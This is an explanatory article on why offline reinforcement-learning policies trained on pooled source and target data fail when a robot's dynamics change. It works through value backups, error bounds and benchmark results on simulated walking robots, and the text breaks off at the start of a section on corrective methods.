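# Why offline reinforcement-learning policies fail under changed dynamics, and how to detect it before deployment

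## What does it mean to transfer an offline policy to a system with different dynamics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Training aims to find a policy, a rule for picking actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The program ordinarily learns by trial and error on the system itself. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the program learns only from previously collected data. They name healthcare, education and robotics, where a bad trial can do harm, as fields that could use it.

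To transfer an offline policy to a system with different dynamics is to train it largely on logs from one system, the source domain, and run it on another, the target domain. Most offline methods assume that the data came from the target, but often there is too little such data. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a short record, whose doctors could draw on the records of other patients with the same illness, although those patients may respond differently to treatment. Similarly, the makers of a walking robot might have logged a million controller steps on it, then built a second robot with shorter thighs and logged only 5,000 steps on that one. This is usually too little data to learn a good gait from, so they would like to use the first robot's data as well. The first robot is then the source and the second is the target.

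### States, actions and values

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (for the robot, joint angles and velocities) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions (torques at the joints). The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward $r(s,a)$ for a walking robot mostly measures forward speed, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away gets about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

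A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Two value functions break this total down. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The value $V(s)$ is the average of the Q-values over the actions that the policy would take in $s$. Algorithms compute them with the Bellman backup:

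$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $s'$. A typical algorithm alternates between repeatedly updating its Q-values with this formula, a step called a backup, and shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest Q-values. The dynamics affect the backup only through $s'$.

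An offline dataset is a list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ collected by running one or more behaviour policies, such as a human operator or a half-trained controller, on the system. Offline learners do not have access to the dynamics $P$, so when the backup needs a next state sampled from $P$, they use the logged $s'$.

### Actions outside the data

Offline learning has a well-known weakness even when every transition comes from the right robot. The backup uses the value of a next action $a'$ chosen by the policy being trained, and the log may not contain that action. Suppose nobody ever recorded the robot driving its knee at full torque while leaning forward. The Q-function is a neural network, so it still outputs a value for that action, but it has to extrapolate, and some extrapolated values are too high. The improvement step favours actions with high values, so it steers the policy towards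 these errors, and the next backup copies them into the values of earlier states. A robot learning online would try the action, fall over, and correct the estimate, but offline training can't make that correction because the log doesn't include the fall.

A dataset's coverage is the part of the state-action space it contains, and Liu and colleagues sort most of the standard remedies by how they keep the policy inside it. One group keeps the policy close to the logged actions by subtracting a penalty $\alpha D(\pi, \pi_b)$ from the objective, where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and $D$ measures how far apart the two policies' action distributions are. TD3_BC, a simple member of this group, penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. The other group estimates values pessimistically. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions the current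 policy proposes and raises those of logged actions, so the policy chooses an unfamiliar action only if its Q-value is still higher after this adjustment.

Most experiments on transfer use a method that avoids the question altogether, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). IQL never evaluates an action that is absent from the data. It fits $V$ to the Q-values of logged actions, fits $Q$ to the logged reward plus the discounted $V$ of the logged next state, and finally trains the policy to imitate logged actions, with more weight on the better ones:

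$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \quad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The $V$ loss is expectile regression, a lopsided version of least squares. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average of the logged actions' values, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best logged action. If a state has two equally frequent logged actions worth 0 and 10, $V$ is 5 for $\tau = 0.5$, 7 for $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 for $\tau = 0.9$. The usual settings for walking robots are $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$, under which the policy in this example would copy the better action and almost ignore the other. But the $Q$ loss still takes $s'$ directly from the log, and IQL does not correct for an $s'$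 that the target robot would never reach. Merged data can therefore spoil a policy even when every action it takes appears in the data.

### Same task, different physics

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, give the formal statement of the transfer problem. There are two Markov decision processes,

$$\mathcal{M}_{src} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_{src}, r, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{M}_{tar} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_{tar}, r, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

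and they differ only in $P$. The learner has ample data from the source and a small budget from the target, and only performance in the target counts. Their definition leaves open whether the learner can still experiment in either domain. In the fully offline version it cannot. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, spell this out: no interaction with the source or the target, only the two fixed datasets.

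The requirement of "same states and actions" excludes a robot with an extra leg. The robot with short thighs qualifies because it has the same sensors and motors as its predecessor, so its logs have the same columns. "Same reward" means the same scoring rule, though two robots that take the same action in the same posture may still end up moving at different speeds.

The dynamics gap is the difference between $P_{src}$ and $P_{tar}$ at the same state and action. Two other kinds of mismatch are easy to confuse with it. If the source robot's task was to walk backwards, its rewards are wrong for the target, but its recorded movements could still be accurate; relabelling the rewards would mend the data. Or the two logs may come from different operators, one timid and one reckless. To see what that changes, write the probability of a logged transition as a product,

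$$d_{\mathcal{D}}(s)\;\pi_b(a \mid s)\;P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $d_{\mathcal{D}}(s)$ is the share of the dataset that state $s$ makes up. A new operator changes the first two factors and leaves the third alone. A new body changes the third, and because it carries the robot to different places it usually changes the first as well. Two logs can therefore look very different with no dynamics gap between them. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier offline methods put the whole difficulty down to the distribution of states and actions, and so had no term for an error in $P$.

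Liu and colleagues define dynamics shift by comparing a dataset with the target system. A shift exists if the policy would use at least one transition whose probability, as estimated from the data, differs from its probability in the target. Taken literally, this definition is very strict. A finite sample from a random system will give slightly wrong probabilities, so even data collected from the target itself would count as shifted. Liu and colleagues accept this and assume deterministic dynamics for their theory, in which case data from the target has no shift.

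The problem was first studied in an online setting. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) trained the agent in the source domain and lowered its reward on transitions that seemed possible only there. They identified these transitions using classifiers trained to tell source from target transitions, and proved that the resulting policy is near-optimal in the target under an assumption about how the two domains relate. The method required live access to both domains. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to fixed datasets in 2022, after observing that offline methods deteriorate steeply as the target dataset shrinks. They tested it in simulations and on a four-legged robot with twelve joints, using simulator data as the source and the physical robot as the target.

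### What changes physically

Nearly all the experiments use four standard simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional, two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and Ant (four legs). Lyu and colleagues define four families of change to these robots and grade each by severity. Kim and colleagues use three of the four families, with a single setting per robot, some of them drastic.

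| Shift | Physical change | Levels in ODRL | Settings of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Strength of gravity; its direction stays the same | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the source | From 9.81 to 4.905 m/s² |
| Friction | Static, dynamic and rolling friction together | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the source | None |
| Kinematic | Range through which certain joints can turn | Easy, medium, hard: Ant's hips go from ±30° to ±24°, ±15° or ±6° | HalfCheetah's back thigh joint and Walker2d's foot joint lose about 99% of their range |
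| Morphology | Size of limbs or torso | Easy, medium, hard: for example, Ant's legs at half length | HalfCheetah's thigh about 99% shorter, Hopper's torso about 56% shorter |

A joint that has lost 99% of its range can barely move, and a thigh shortened by 99% is almost entirely missing. Results under these settings apply to a robot with a serious injury or a different build, a much larger change than the everyday variation between two units from the same production line. At the mild end, limiting Ant's hips to ±24° makes it only slightly stiff. Liu and colleagues use different changes, altering the body's mass and the noise in its joints.

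Lyu and colleagues note that their benchmark moves policies from one simulation to another, and that a real machine may combine several of these shifts at once.

### Datasets and scores

The source data mostly come from *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark collection of offline datasets released by Justin Fu and colleagues. For each walking figure it offers several grades of data, whose names recur in results tables. "Medium" data are a million transitions from a controller whose training was stopped partway. "Medium-replay" data are all the transitions that controller experienced up to that point, including its clumsy early attempts, and number between 0.2 and 0.4 million. "Medium-expert" data are half expert and half weaker data, about two million transitions in all. Other sets are purely random or purely expert. *Minari* (2026), a public library of such datasets, hosts 31 from D4RL, along with the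 scripts that generated them, so anyone can produce a variant with another policy.

D4RL has only one version of each body. ODRL adds 20 altered versions of each of the four bodies, for a total of 80 walking tasks, along with 18 mazes and 24 tasks for a robotic hand. Its offline target datasets for the walking and hand tasks hold 5,000 transitions each. Lyu and colleagues kept them small because existing algorithms can learn well from a large target dataset, which would make source data unnecessary. When an algorithm trains on both offline datasets, their code draws 128 transitions from each for every update, so the source data has a weight of one half in the training loss, even where source transitions outnumber target transitions by 200 to one.

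Papers differ in how much target data they call scarce. Kim and colleagues use ODRL's scale, with 0.2 to 2 million source transitions and at most 5,000 target transitions. Liu and colleagues use a tenth of a D4RL dataset as the target data. Given the dataset sizes above, that is roughly 20,000 to 200,000 transitions, or four to forty times the 5,000 maximum.

The two camps also differ in whether they alter the source or the target. ODRL and the experiments of Kim and colleagues use the unmodified robot as the source and an altered one as the target. Liu and colleagues do the reverse in their main benchmark, though two of their smaller demonstrations restrict the target, one with an obstacle and the other with a stiff leg. The direction affects how to interpret a result, because a policy that moves to a robot with a locked joint may need a gait that no source transition shows, whereas a policy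 that moves to the unmodified robot can use the full range of movement.

Results come as normalised scores. Write $J_{\text{random}}$ and $J_{\text{expert}}$ for what a random and an expert policy earn. A policy that earns $J$ then scores

$$100 \cdot \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

All three returns are measured in the target domain. A score of 0 means no better than random and 100 means as good as the expert, but scores can fall outside this range. One results table of Liu and colleagues runs from −0.5 to 111.0. The scale also depends on the shift. In the reference values that Kim and colleagues use, the HalfCheetah expert's return is about 9,714 under the morphology shift but only 7,065 under the kinematic shift, while the random policy's return is −280 under both. A return of 4,717 would therefore score 50 on the robot without a thigh and 68 on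 the one with the locked joint.

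## How does mismatched data turn into a bad policy?

Pooled training runs an ordinary offline algorithm on source and target logs merged without correction. The merged log doesn't record which robot produced each entry, so the algorithm treats every logged next state as one the target robot could reach. Suppose the source robot jumped a ditch and landed upright on the far side, but the target robot, which has short thighs, would have fallen in. The Bellman backup bases the jump's value on the value of standing on the far side, and later backups pass that value on to the states leading up to the ditch. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest values, which now include the jump, so the target robot jumps and falls in.

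### The jump in numbers

The robot at the ditch can jump or walk round. Jumping earns 10 in the source, where the robot collects a reward on the far side, and 0 in the target. Walking round earns 6 in both. The reward comes only after landing, so the two systems can share a reward function and differ only in where the jump leads. The merged log holds 1,000 records of jumping (990 from the source and 10 from the target) and 1,000 of walking round.

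A Q-function fitted by least squares settles on the average outcome of each action:

$$Q(\text{jump}) = \frac{990 \times 10 + 10 \times 0}{1000} = 9.9, \qquad Q(\text{walk round}) = 6.$$

The policy jumps and earns 0 when it could have earned 6. The ten target records are correct, but the source records outnumber them, and the policy would walk round only if the source supplied less than 60% of the jump records. IQL also learns to jump. At the usual settings of $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$, it values the state at 8.73, and its policy loss weights a jump record about 120,000 times as heavily as a record of walking round.

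Assuming ten target records of the jump is also generous, because with 5,000 target transitions and a million from the source, many source actions will have no counterpart in the target log. The pooled value of such an action is its source value, since there are no target records to lower it.

The error also spreads to places where the two robots behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.99, a backup based on jumping the ditch values the approach from ten steps away at $0.99^{10} \times 9.9 \approx 8.95$. The correct value for a robot that walks round is 5.43. If another path from the same spot is worth 8 in both systems, the policy heads for the ditch instead. An engineer who compared the two robots' transitions at that spot would find no dynamics gap.

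Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this delay with two hopping robots that both raise a leg to 0.2 metres at 45 degrees. The records of that movement look almost the same, but the robot with the light upper body then makes a long jump and lands safely, while the one with the heavy upper body topples forward. Liu and Long conclude that similar transitions can mislead training. When a source record matches the target exactly, the harm comes from later source records, which make the next state look safe. The matching record's own backup is correct as long as the value of that next state is correct. Liu and Long also plot logged returns for matching regions of the two datasets and find high returns in one where the other has low ones, although different data-collecting policies could explain part of that difference.

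Liu and colleagues (2022) observed the overvalued action directly in a two-dimensional map with an obstacle in the target version but not the source. They trained on the merged data with MPO, which imitates actions using weights that grow exponentially with their Q-values. The resulting policy did not adapt to the obstacle. When they reduced the reward on source transitions that were unlikely in the target, the Q-values of the obstructed moves were lower and the policy transferred. The map is a toy, but the faulty Q-values are visible in it, whereas researchers usually report only the final score for experiments on walking robots.

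### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Standard offline methods guard against actions with little data, but the jump has 1,000 records. A penalty for straying from the logged behaviour would not stop the policy from jumping, because half of the logged decisions at the ditch are jumps. If the source operator had jumped more often, the penalty would favour jumping. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions the policy proposes and raises those of logged actions. The jump is both, so the two adjustments work in opposite directions.

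*Beyond OOD State Actions* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a theorem behind BCQ, an early offline method. Under deterministic dynamics, if the log contains every state-action pair that the policy uses, the transition probabilities estimated from the log are correct at those pairs, and the log gives an exact evaluation of the policy. When the log merges source and target data, the policy can meet this condition and still be evaluated wrongly, because some of the logged next states come from the source system. A lemma in the paper therefore states that keeping the policy within the merged data cannot guarantee zero error in the target. The paper adds that source data can draw the policy towards source transitions as long as those transitions have high values.

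Methods that learn a model of the dynamics have a similar problem. MOPO, for example, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever its model is uncertain, assuming that this uncertainty is an upper bound on the model's error. But several models trained on 990 successful landings will all predict that the robot lands, so the measured uncertainty will be low even if that prediction is wrong for the target robot. Adding source data lowers the model's uncertainty further, but Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that it does not reduce this error, because every new record describes the source robot.

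Pessimism about outcomes, rather than about unfamiliar actions, could steer the policy away from the jump, since ten of the recorded jumps end in the ditch. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) proposes a Bellman backup of this kind, which is conservative about transitions outside the target's dynamics. It also notes that simply merging the data leads to diverging policies and poor performance. But a backup that used only the worst recorded outcome would rule out the jump after a few unlucky falls, even in a target where it usually succeeded.

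### Dynamics shift depends on the policy

The definition of dynamics shift in Liu and colleagues (2022), which the previous section gave in words, shows exactly when a log becomes misleading. Let $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ be the share of the logged attempts at action $a$ in state $s$ that led to $s'$, with 0 for any transition absent from the log. Let $d^{\pi}_{\hat{M}}(s)$ be the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ would visit $s$ in an imaginary system $\hat{M}$ that followed $\hat{P}$. Dynamics shift exists if at least one transition satisfies both

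$$d^{\pi}_{\hat{M}}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) \neq P_{tar}(s' \mid s,a).$$

The merged log gives a jump at the ditch a 0.99 probability of landing on the far side, but the true probability for the target is 0. Shift therefore exists for any policy that reaches the ditch and ever jumps, but not for one that always walks round, provided the rest of the log is accurate. Whether the log is sound for evaluation thus depends on the policy. Because training changes the policy, a log that is harmless at first can become misleading once the policy begins to jump.

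Their lemma connects the definition to the backup. Write $\mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{src}$ for the backup computed from the source log and $\mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{tar}$ for the one computed with the target's true dynamics. Under dynamics shift, $\mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{src} Q(s,a) \neq \mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{tar} Q(s,a)$ for some state in the source log and some action that the policy takes there. The rewards cancel, which leaves

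$$\mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{src} Q(s,a) - \mathcal{B}^{\pi}_{tar} Q(s,a) = \gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}_{src}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{tar}}[V(s')] \Big),$$

where $V(s')$ averages $Q$ over the policy's actions in $s'$. For the jump, the difference is 10. Further training on the same records cannot remove it, because each backup brings the same error back in. The lemma puts no number on the difference, and it needs a Q-function that distinguishes the two next states. If both are worth the same, the two backups agree even though the dynamics do not.

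### From one wrong value to a lost return

To get from single backups to the return, define the value discrepancy at a state and action as

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{src}}[V^{\pi}_{tar}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{tar}}[V^{\pi}_{tar}(s')].$$

Both terms use the target's value function, so the discrepancy is what the target robot would gain if the source's physics moved it for one step only. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an identity called the telescoping lemma to express the whole difference in return in terms of this discrepancy.

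The proof lets one fixed policy run in the source for a while and then switches it to the target. Let $W_j$ be its expected return when the first $j$ transitions follow the source dynamics and all later ones follow the target's. Then $W_0$ is the return in the target, and $W_j$ approaches the return in the source as $j$ grows, so

$$J_{src}(\pi) - J_{tar}(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W_{j+1} - W_j).$$

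The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ are identical up to state $s_j$ and action $a_j$. They separate at the next transition, which follows the target dynamics in $W_j$ and the source dynamics in $W_{j+1}$. From there on both stay in the target, so the next state is worth $V^{\pi}_{tar}(s_{j+1})$ in either case. Discounting back to the start gives

$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{\,j+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_j, a_j)\big],$$

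with the average taken over the states and actions that the policy reaches at step $j$ in the source. Now let $\rho^{\pi}_{src}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ be the discounted share of its time that the policy spends at each state and action in the source. Adding up the terms gives the identity:

$$J_{src}(\pi) - J_{tar}(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho^{\pi}_{src}}\big[\Delta(s,a)\big].$$

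The ditch provides a check. A policy that starts there and jumps spends a discounted share of $1 - \gamma = 0.01$ of its time on that first step. The far side must be worth $10/0.99 \approx 10.1$ for the jump to be worth 10. The right-hand side is then $99 \times 0.01 \times 10.1 = 10$, which matches the difference between 10 in the source and 0 in the target. (In their main text Xu and colleagues define performance as an average reward, for which the factor would be $\gamma$ alone. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ belongs to the discounted sum used here and by Kim and colleagues.)

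The identity holds for any two systems with the same rewards and starting states, so it also covers the imaginary system that a merged log describes. Let that system follow the source dynamics with probability $\lambda$ and the target's otherwise. This multiplies the value discrepancy by $\lambda$, and at the ditch, where $\lambda$ is 0.99, the difference in return is 9.9. In a real log $\lambda$ varies from one state-action pair to the next, with the number of records that each robot contributed. Pooled training looks for the policy with the highest return in this imaginary system, and

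$$J_{mix}(\pi) = J_{tar}(\pi) + \big(J_{mix}(\pi) - J_{tar}(\pi)\big).$$

A policy's score on the logged data is its return in the target environment plus the amount by which the log overstates that return. Walking round scores 6 + 0 and jumping scores 0 + 9.9, so the search prefers jumping even though it returns 0 in the target. In general, the search favours policies whose returns the log overstates. Even if the overstatement is small for most policies, training can still pick one for which it is large.

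*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the resulting loss. A policy that is optimal in a wrong model falls short of the truly optimal policy by at most the sum of the model's errors in estimating the two policies' values. In the ditch example, the error is 0 for the truly optimal policy and 9.9 for the chosen one, so the loss can be at most 9.9, and it is actually 6.

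### A bound of 198 on a scale of 200

Nobody knows the target's value function before deployment, so theorists often replace the value discrepancy with a quantity that involves only the dynamics. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, no state can be worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the value discrepancy is at most $2 D_{TV}\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Inserting this into the identity gives

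$$J_{src}(\pi) - J_{tar}(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}_{src}}\Big[D_{TV}\big(P_{src}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_{tar}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Xu and colleagues prove this form, and Kim and colleagues extend it to mixtures. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and an average distance of 0.01, meaning that the two systems disagree about 1% of the probability. The bound is then

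$$\frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.0001} \times 0.01 = 198.$$

Returns on this scale run from −100 to 100. For a policy that earns a perfect 100 in the source, the bound guarantees a return of at least −98 in the target, only 2 above the minimum. The bound shows how a small error per step can ruin a policy, since one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps and the other from how much a single state can be worth. It does not predict how much a given policy will lose.

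Part of the slack comes from the way errors accumulate. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proofs let the two systems drift apart by a fresh 1% at every step without end, although two distributions cannot differ by more than 100%. They track the overlap instead, which after $t$ steps is still at least $0.99^t$. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and rewards run from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference in return is

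$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 49.7. On the scale from −100 to 100 it doubles to 99.5, which is half the earlier figure. Their two-state example shows that no smaller bound is possible. In it, one system stays in the good state forever, while the other moves to the bad state with probability 0.01 per step and never returns.

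The smaller number holds only if the distance stays below 0.01 everywhere. If 0.01 is only an average, the whole difference can occur in a single step, and the loss can reach 198. Three cases with the same average distance illustrate this. In the second and third, the reward is 1 per step until a fall and −1 per step afterwards.

| Where the average distance of 0.01 lies | Return lost in the target |
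|---|---|
| Between next states that are worth the same in the target | 0 |
| A 1% chance of falling at every step | 99.5 |
| A certain fall on the first step, and no difference afterwards | 198 |

For the walking robots, total variation is even less informative. MuJoCo computes the next state deterministically, so if two next states differ even in the sixth decimal place, their distributions do not overlap and the total variation distance is 1. Any change in gravity that alters every next state therefore gives a bound of 19,800, whether the change is a tenth of a percent or a half.

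Xu and colleagues therefore prefer the bound that keeps the value discrepancy. They also derive a version for a fixed source log, with averages over the states and actions that the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ visits in the source:

$$J_{tar}(\pi) \ge J_{src}(\pi) - \frac{4 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi_b, \pi)\big] - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta(s,a)|\big].$$

Staying close to the logged actions shrinks the term with $D_{TV}(\pi_b, \pi)$, but the value discrepancy remains even if the policy copies the behaviour policy exactly. This discrepancy corresponds to the jump that 990 records support.

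### Flat values and falls

Suppose a heavier torso tilts a robot two degrees further forward after each push. If the robot is upright in mid-stride, it recovers and loses perhaps 0.1 in value. If it is already leaning as far as it can, the same two degrees tip it over and it loses nearly all its future reward, around 100 at one unit per step. The physical difference is the same in both postures, but the value discrepancy is a thousand times larger in the second. The contrast is greater in Hopper and Walker2d because their simulations end the episode when the torso drops or tips too far. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so a cheetah that stumbles can regain speed.

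Correcting for harmless differences in dynamics can itself make a policy fail. Xu and colleagues built two small mazes, a source and a target, with different layouts and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They marked four positions where certain moves lead to different squares in the two mazes, but those squares have similar values in the target. With the reward correction of Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent got stuck in a room. This correction is the logarithm of the ratio between the target and source probabilities of a transition, so it becomes a huge penalty when the target probability is close to zero, even if the outcome barely affects the return. Xu and colleagues' method keeps a source transition if the next states in the source and target have similar target values, and its policy reached the goal.

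Xu and colleagues' experiments on walking robots show that the apparent size of the gap can also mislead. Policies trained on every source transition did very well on robots with restricted joints and failed on robots with altered bodies. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a less significant shift from the joint restrictions. But when they estimated how well source transitions agree with the target's values, they found lower agreement under restricted joints in all four robots. They suggest that the limited joint ranges may cause a mismatch in the states themselves. A smaller gap on that estimate therefore does not explain why the unfiltered data was useful there. Unlike a fully offline policy, these policies could also practise in the target for 100,000 steps, which gave them a chance to correct overvalued actions.

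### Too little target data

Target-only training runs the same algorithm on the scarce target log alone, which removes the contamination from the source data but introduces a different failure. At the usual limit of 1,000 steps per episode, 5,000 transitions amount to five complete runs. A neural network can nearly memorise them, and the resulting policy may do well as long as the robot stays close to those five paths. But a slightly different starting posture or a small error in one action carries the robot to a state unlike any in the log. The values and actions there are extrapolations, and each poor action can take the robot further from the data.

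In the ditch example, both approaches fail if the target log contains only the ten failed jumps and no records of walking round. A target-only algorithm that stays close to its data will jump, because its data contains no other action, and earn 0. Pooled training includes the source's records of walking round, which are valid in the target, but it values the jump at 9.9 and so also earns 0. To earn 6 by walking round, an algorithm has to use the target's records for the jump and the source's records for walking round.

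Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of scarce data by cutting the target data to a tenth. They ran six algorithms on Hopper and Walker2d with four grades of data each, and the score fell in 42 of the 48 comparisons. Conservative Q-learning on Walker2d's medium-expert data dropped from 111.0 to 49.5. BEAR, which keeps the policy near the logged actions, went from 96.3 to 0.8 on Hopper's medium-expert data. A few results rose, one of them from 1.9 to 34.5, but that increase reflects the algorithm's poor result on the full dataset more than any benefit of having less data.

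They then added a full-sized source dataset from a robot with a different body mass, about ten times the size of the reduced target data. Training on the merged data beat training on the reduced target data alone in 31 of the 48 comparisons and did worse in 17. Results depended heavily on the robot: merging lowered the score in 13 of 24 comparisons on Hopper but in only 4 of 24 on Walker2d. With conservative Q-learning on Walker2d's medium data, merging raised the score from 42.9 to 80.0, slightly above the 79.2 from the full target dataset. With the same algorithm on Hopper's medium-replay data, it lowered the score from 9.6 to 1.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that merging brought no substantial improvement, which understates the gains on Walker2d. In their later experiments, Liu and colleagues (2023) again found that merging gave most offline methods no significant gain over the reduced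 target data and lowered the score on several tasks.

A training set can take its range of states from one set of records and its dynamics from another. Kim and colleagues tested this on a HalfCheetah with a drastically altered body. Training on the target data alone and reusing all the source data both brought only limited gains. Selecting the source transitions nearest to the target data did little better. Generating extra transitions from the target data alone also did little better, because it tends to stay close to the states already in that data. Their method did much better on this robot. It uses source states to widen the range of postures, discards the next states recorded in the source data, and predicts new ones with a model trained only on target transitions. That model also makes errors, which can grow as the postures move further from the target data.

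## How badly do policies fail when gravity, joints or body shape change?

Kim and colleagues compared Target-aligned Coverage Expansion (TCE), the method that did well on the altered HalfCheetah, with six other ways of using the same logs, including pooled training with IQL. The tests covered four walking robots, three grades of source data (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert) and three grades of target data (medium, medium-expert and expert), which makes 36 source-target pairs for each kind of shift and 108 in all. Each target log holds at most 5,000 transitions, and each score is the average of five training runs with different random seeds.

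Pooled IQL averages 22.2 when the body changes shape, 33.1 when joints lose part of their range and 22.9 when gravity halves. Since 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert in the target, pooling gets a fifth to a third of the way. The robots differ a great deal, as the averages over each robot's nine pairs show:

| Pooled IQL | Morphology | Kinematic | Halved gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.7 | 11.6 | 33.5 |
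| Hopper | 12.6 | 52.4 | 14.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.1 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Ant | 36.3 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| All four | 22.2 | 33.1 | 22.9 |

The robot with the highest score in each column has the lowest score in another. Ant scores highest with a new body but lowest under weak gravity, where HalfCheetah scores highest. HalfCheetah scores lowest with a stiff joint. It is therefore hard to predict from the kind of shift alone how badly a policy will do.

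The changes also differ in size. Under morphology shift, HalfCheetah loses nearly all of its thigh, but parts of Ant's front legs shrink by only 20%, which may be why Ant scores highest in that column. But size does not explain all the differences in score. Hopper's thigh joint loses 90% of its range and its foot joint 60%, yet pooled IQL still scores 79.9 on one of the nine pairs. Gravity is halved for every robot, and the average scores still range from 12.7 to 33.5.

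### A good target log that pooling wastes

Policies lose the most when the body is altered and the target data come from an expert. With a medium source log and an expert target log, pooled IQL scores 8.5 on the HalfCheetah without a thigh, and TCE scores 81.7. Their raw returns are about 570 and 7,880, compared with 9,714 for the expert. Both methods used the same two logs, so TCE's result shows that the altered body can still run fast and that the logs contained enough information to learn how.

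On the Hopper with the short torso, pooled IQL scored between 9.8 and 14.1 on all nine pairs, regardless of log quality. A score near 13 is a return of about 400, compared with 3,153 for the expert. TCE scored 99.8 there on two of the three pairs with expert target data and 97.9 on the third.

Averaged over the four altered bodies, pooled IQL scores worse as the target data improves, with 25.6 on medium logs, 23.8 on medium-expert logs and 17.1 on expert logs. TCE averages 43.4, 43.0 and 85.8 on the same logs. One likely reason for pooled IQL's decline is that an expert repeats the same efficient gait, so its 5,000 transitions cover a narrow range of states, and everywhere else the pooled values come from the wrong body. Moving from medium to expert target logs lowers pooled IQL's score by only four points under kinematic shift and raises it by one and a half points under halved gravity.

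Better source data do not help pooling either. Under morphology shift, its average score is 24.8 with medium source logs and 24.5 with medium-expert logs, although half of the medium-expert data come from an expert. Lyu and colleagues also found that even an expert source log did not reliably raise the score when the learner could interact with the target environment.

### What the corrective methods do with source data

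These methods all try to keep wrong next states from setting the policy's values, but they differ in what they do with the source transitions.

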